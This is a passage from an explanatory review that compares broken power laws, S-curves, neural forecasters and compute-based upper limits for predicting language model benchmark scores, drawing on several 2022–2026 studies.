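Here x is compute, model size or the amount of training data, and a is the limit that y approaches. When x is far below d, the last factor is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent −c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent is −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f sets how gradually the exponent changes.

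For example, if c₀ is 0.1 and c₁ is 0.3, a tenfold increase in x reduces the part of y above the limit by 21% before the break and by 60% after it. Each additional break multiplies the formula by another factor of the same kind. Unlike an ordinary power law, the curve can change direction, so it can describe systems that temporarily get worse as they grow.

Caballero and colleagues compared the broken power law with four simpler curves on 72 image classification tasks and 20 language tasks. They fitted each curve to results from smaller training datasets and extrapolated to larger ones. The broken power law gave the best forecast on 50 of the image tasks (69%) and 15 of the language tasks (75%). A power law without a floor was best on two image tasks and two language tasks, and a power law with a floor was best on three image tasks and one language task.

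The advantage varied a lot. For one network on ImageNet, the broken law reduced the forecast error from about 13% to less than 1%. For another network on Caltech101, a smaller image benchmark, the broken law's error was about one and a half times that of the plain power law.

The broken law also needs data from beyond the break. Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp transition at around 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only if the data included models trained on at least 720 examples, even though they had averaged over 1,000 training runs at each dataset size. The method can therefore be used to forecast how progress continues after a sudden improvement, but not to predict the improvement from the flat stretch before it.

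### Later comparisons

In two later tests on language models, the broken law had a larger average error than simpler curves.

Xu and colleagues at ByteDance used eight smaller models to forecast a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks. The broken law's average error was 5.17 percentage points, compared with 3.10 for a simpler curve fitted directly to compute. The broken law was the most accurate method on one benchmark, with an error of 0.82 points, but its error on another was 13.05 points.

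At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested a power law with only two constants:

−log(Q) = A · C^(−α)

Q is the benchmark score, rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score is 1. Suppose −log(Q) follows a power law in compute, halving with every tenfold increase. If one model scores 6%, the next four, each trained with ten times as much compute as the one before, score 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. A power law in −log(Q) therefore produces an S-curve in the score.

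Krajewski and colleagues fitted both curves to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then forecast models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table shows the average errors from both studies, in percentage points.

| Test | Broken law | Simpler direct curve | Two-step route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 8 benchmarks | 5.2 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | 2.5 | 2.0 | Not included |
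| Krajewski and colleagues, comparison with the two-step route | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.4–4.7 |

Krajewski and colleagues say the last row is also an average over all benchmarks, but they report lower errors there for the two direct curves than in the row above.

Neither the broken law nor the simpler curve was clearly better, as each was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks. In the comparison that included the two-step route, though, the broken law fitted the smaller models more closely but forecast the larger ones less accurately. The broken law has six adjustable constants, and having too many often produces this result.

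The two-step route did worst in both studies. Krajewski and colleagues think the second curve amplifies errors in the predicted loss, as in the example above. That is plausible, but on average their two-step curves also fitted the smaller models worse than the direct power law did, so a poor choice of second curve may be part of the reason.

Xu and colleagues got their best result by dividing each benchmark into groups of similar questions. They asked each small model every question 100 times and grouped the questions by how the success rate changed with model size. They then fitted a separate curve to each group, set aside the groups without a usable trend, and estimated the full score from the rest. This reduced the average error to 1.55 points and the worst to 2.68. For a model with a different architecture, the average error rose to 3.11 points and the worst to 8.11. Each test had only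 one large model to predict, so these averages could easily change with a different one.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken power law to several inputs that change at once, such as model size, data and training steps. It reports considerably more accurate extrapolations than with other curves. The 2022 paper made the same claim for its own formula before others tested it.

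### How often scores follow a simple trend

All these methods assume that a benchmark has a regular trend to extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study. After a simple transformation of the loss, scores closely fit a straight line on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear line, had no trend, or fell as models improved.

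*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites this result as evidence that only a minority of such laws extrapolate reliably. This slightly overstates the result, because the 39% is the share of tasks that fit a simple trend, not the share of forecasts that turned out right. A task with a sudden jump counts as irregular even if an S-curve would fit it well. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that an irregular task may become predictable with a better method.

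To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues' second finding, which is harder to avoid, is that the choice of validation text can reverse the result. They compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, measuring loss first on C4 and then on code in 100 programming languages. The table shows which training data seemed to give the better score at a given loss.

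| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | No difference | C4 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama | C4 |

The models and their scores are the same in both columns, and only the loss changes, which moves each model's point sideways on the graph. RedPajama contains a lot of code, so models trained on it probably predict code better without being any better at answering questions about a conversation, which makes their scores look low for their loss. A curve from loss to score can therefore fail on a model trained on different data, even if the benchmark and the validation text stay the same.

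The same benchmark can also behave differently in two studies. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two projects and found clearly different trends in three of them. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one project but improved smoothly in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project only because that project's models covered a narrow range of losses.

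Similar failures occur outside ordinary language. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) studied models trained on descriptions of molecules. Their loss fell steadily with more data and larger models, as a scaling law predicts, but the loss didn't always predict how well they did on later chemistry tasks.

Keeping the training data fixed partly solves the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss then corresponds to capability even when model size, architecture and training settings change. The correspondence can't be exact, because the models in Xu and colleagues' study shared a data distribution and still scored differently at the same loss. Changing the data can also remove a trend. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

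### Forecasting from earlier scores

Hu and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the 39% study, responded by replacing the fixed formula with a small neural network. They trained it to forecast a language model's scores for the rest of training from its scores during the first 20%. The network also uses the model's loss on individual words rather than its average loss. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve fitted to average loss.

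In this test, Hu and colleagues used the true loss at each later stage as input to the S-curve and the broken law, which removed all error from the first step. Both curves still had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. The second step can therefore fail even when the predicted loss is perfect.

The broken law did worse than the S-curve on six of the ten benchmarks that Hu and colleagues list separately, but the two averages over all ten are nearly equal (3.5 and 3.6 points).

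Most of the network's advantage seems to come from the early scores. Averaged over the same ten benchmarks, the error is 1.8 points for the full network, 2.1 for a version that uses no loss, and 2.8 for a version that uses the average loss. The S-curve did not use a run's early scores, so the comparison with it partly reflects a difference in available data. That comparison also concerns later stages of the same training run, and early scores don't exist for a larger model that nobody has started training.

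Hu and colleagues also give a range with each forecast. Their 80% ranges contained the actual score 77.6% of the time. Ordinary curve fitting produces a single line without a range. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out this weakness in both plain and broken power laws.

### Upper limits on scores at a given compute

Models trained with similar compute often score very differently, because developers use different data and post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished one. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore try to predict the best score developers can realistically reach with a given amount of compute.

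For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models at a given compute stay below:

limit = y₀ + h · σ(a + β · log₁₀ C), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the compute used to train the base model, y₀ is the lowest value of the limit, and h is the height of the S-curve. The fit penalises a score above the limit 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve towards the upper edge of the data.

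Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing evaluations, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. For the main test, they split the leaderboard models into four periods. The first ran to June 2024, and the other three were the quarters from then to March 2025. They fitted the limit in one period and tested it on models from the next, across six benchmarks.

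The table shows the average results on later models. Coverage error is the difference between the intended 98% and the share of models that stayed below the limit. Quantile loss is the average penalty from the fitting rule. Lower values are better for both.

| Limit | Coverage error | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|
| One constant for all compute levels | 3.60 points | 0.00623 |
| Separate constant for each compute range | 2.81 points | 0.00500 |
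| Flexible rising curve | 2.41 points | 0.00492 |
| S-curve | 2.21 points | 0.00493 |

Coverage error alone is a weak test here. A useless limit of 100% for every model would have a coverage error of exactly 2 points, slightly better than the S-curve. The quantile loss is more informative because it also penalises limits that are too high. By this measure, the S-curve is about 21% better than a constant limit, so compute helps to predict the best available score. But the S-curve has almost no advantage over separate constants, so the test provides little evidence about the exact shape.

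On four of the six benchmarks, the coverage error stayed within 2 points, so at least 96% of the newer models scored below the old limit. These four mainly test knowledge and general reasoning. The limits were less stable on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. In the earliest comparison, too many newer models exceeded the limit on both.

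Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The limits from the leaderboard generally held for these models. MATH Level 5 was again the main exception, and its limit rose mostly among models trained with a lot of compute.

In a separate fit based on model size, the estimated limit on MATH Level 5 for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. The limit on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, was stable from one quarter to the next in the main test, but in this fit it rose from 15% to 52% over several years. Longer training may explain part of both increases, because a model of the same size uses more compute if it trains on more text.

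The main test also didn't extrapolate in compute, because Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of periods only over the range of compute that both covered. At 10²⁴ operations, they estimate limits of 54% on MATH Level 5 and 83% on IFEval, but the test gives no evidence about models trained with more compute than any in the data.

The rise in mathematics scores shows the main weakness of using compute alone. Only the base model's compute is counted, so better post-training can raise a score without changing the compute figure. Release date captures some of that improvement, which may be why Pimpale and colleagues, using an intermediate measure of capability, forecast leading models better from release date than from compute.
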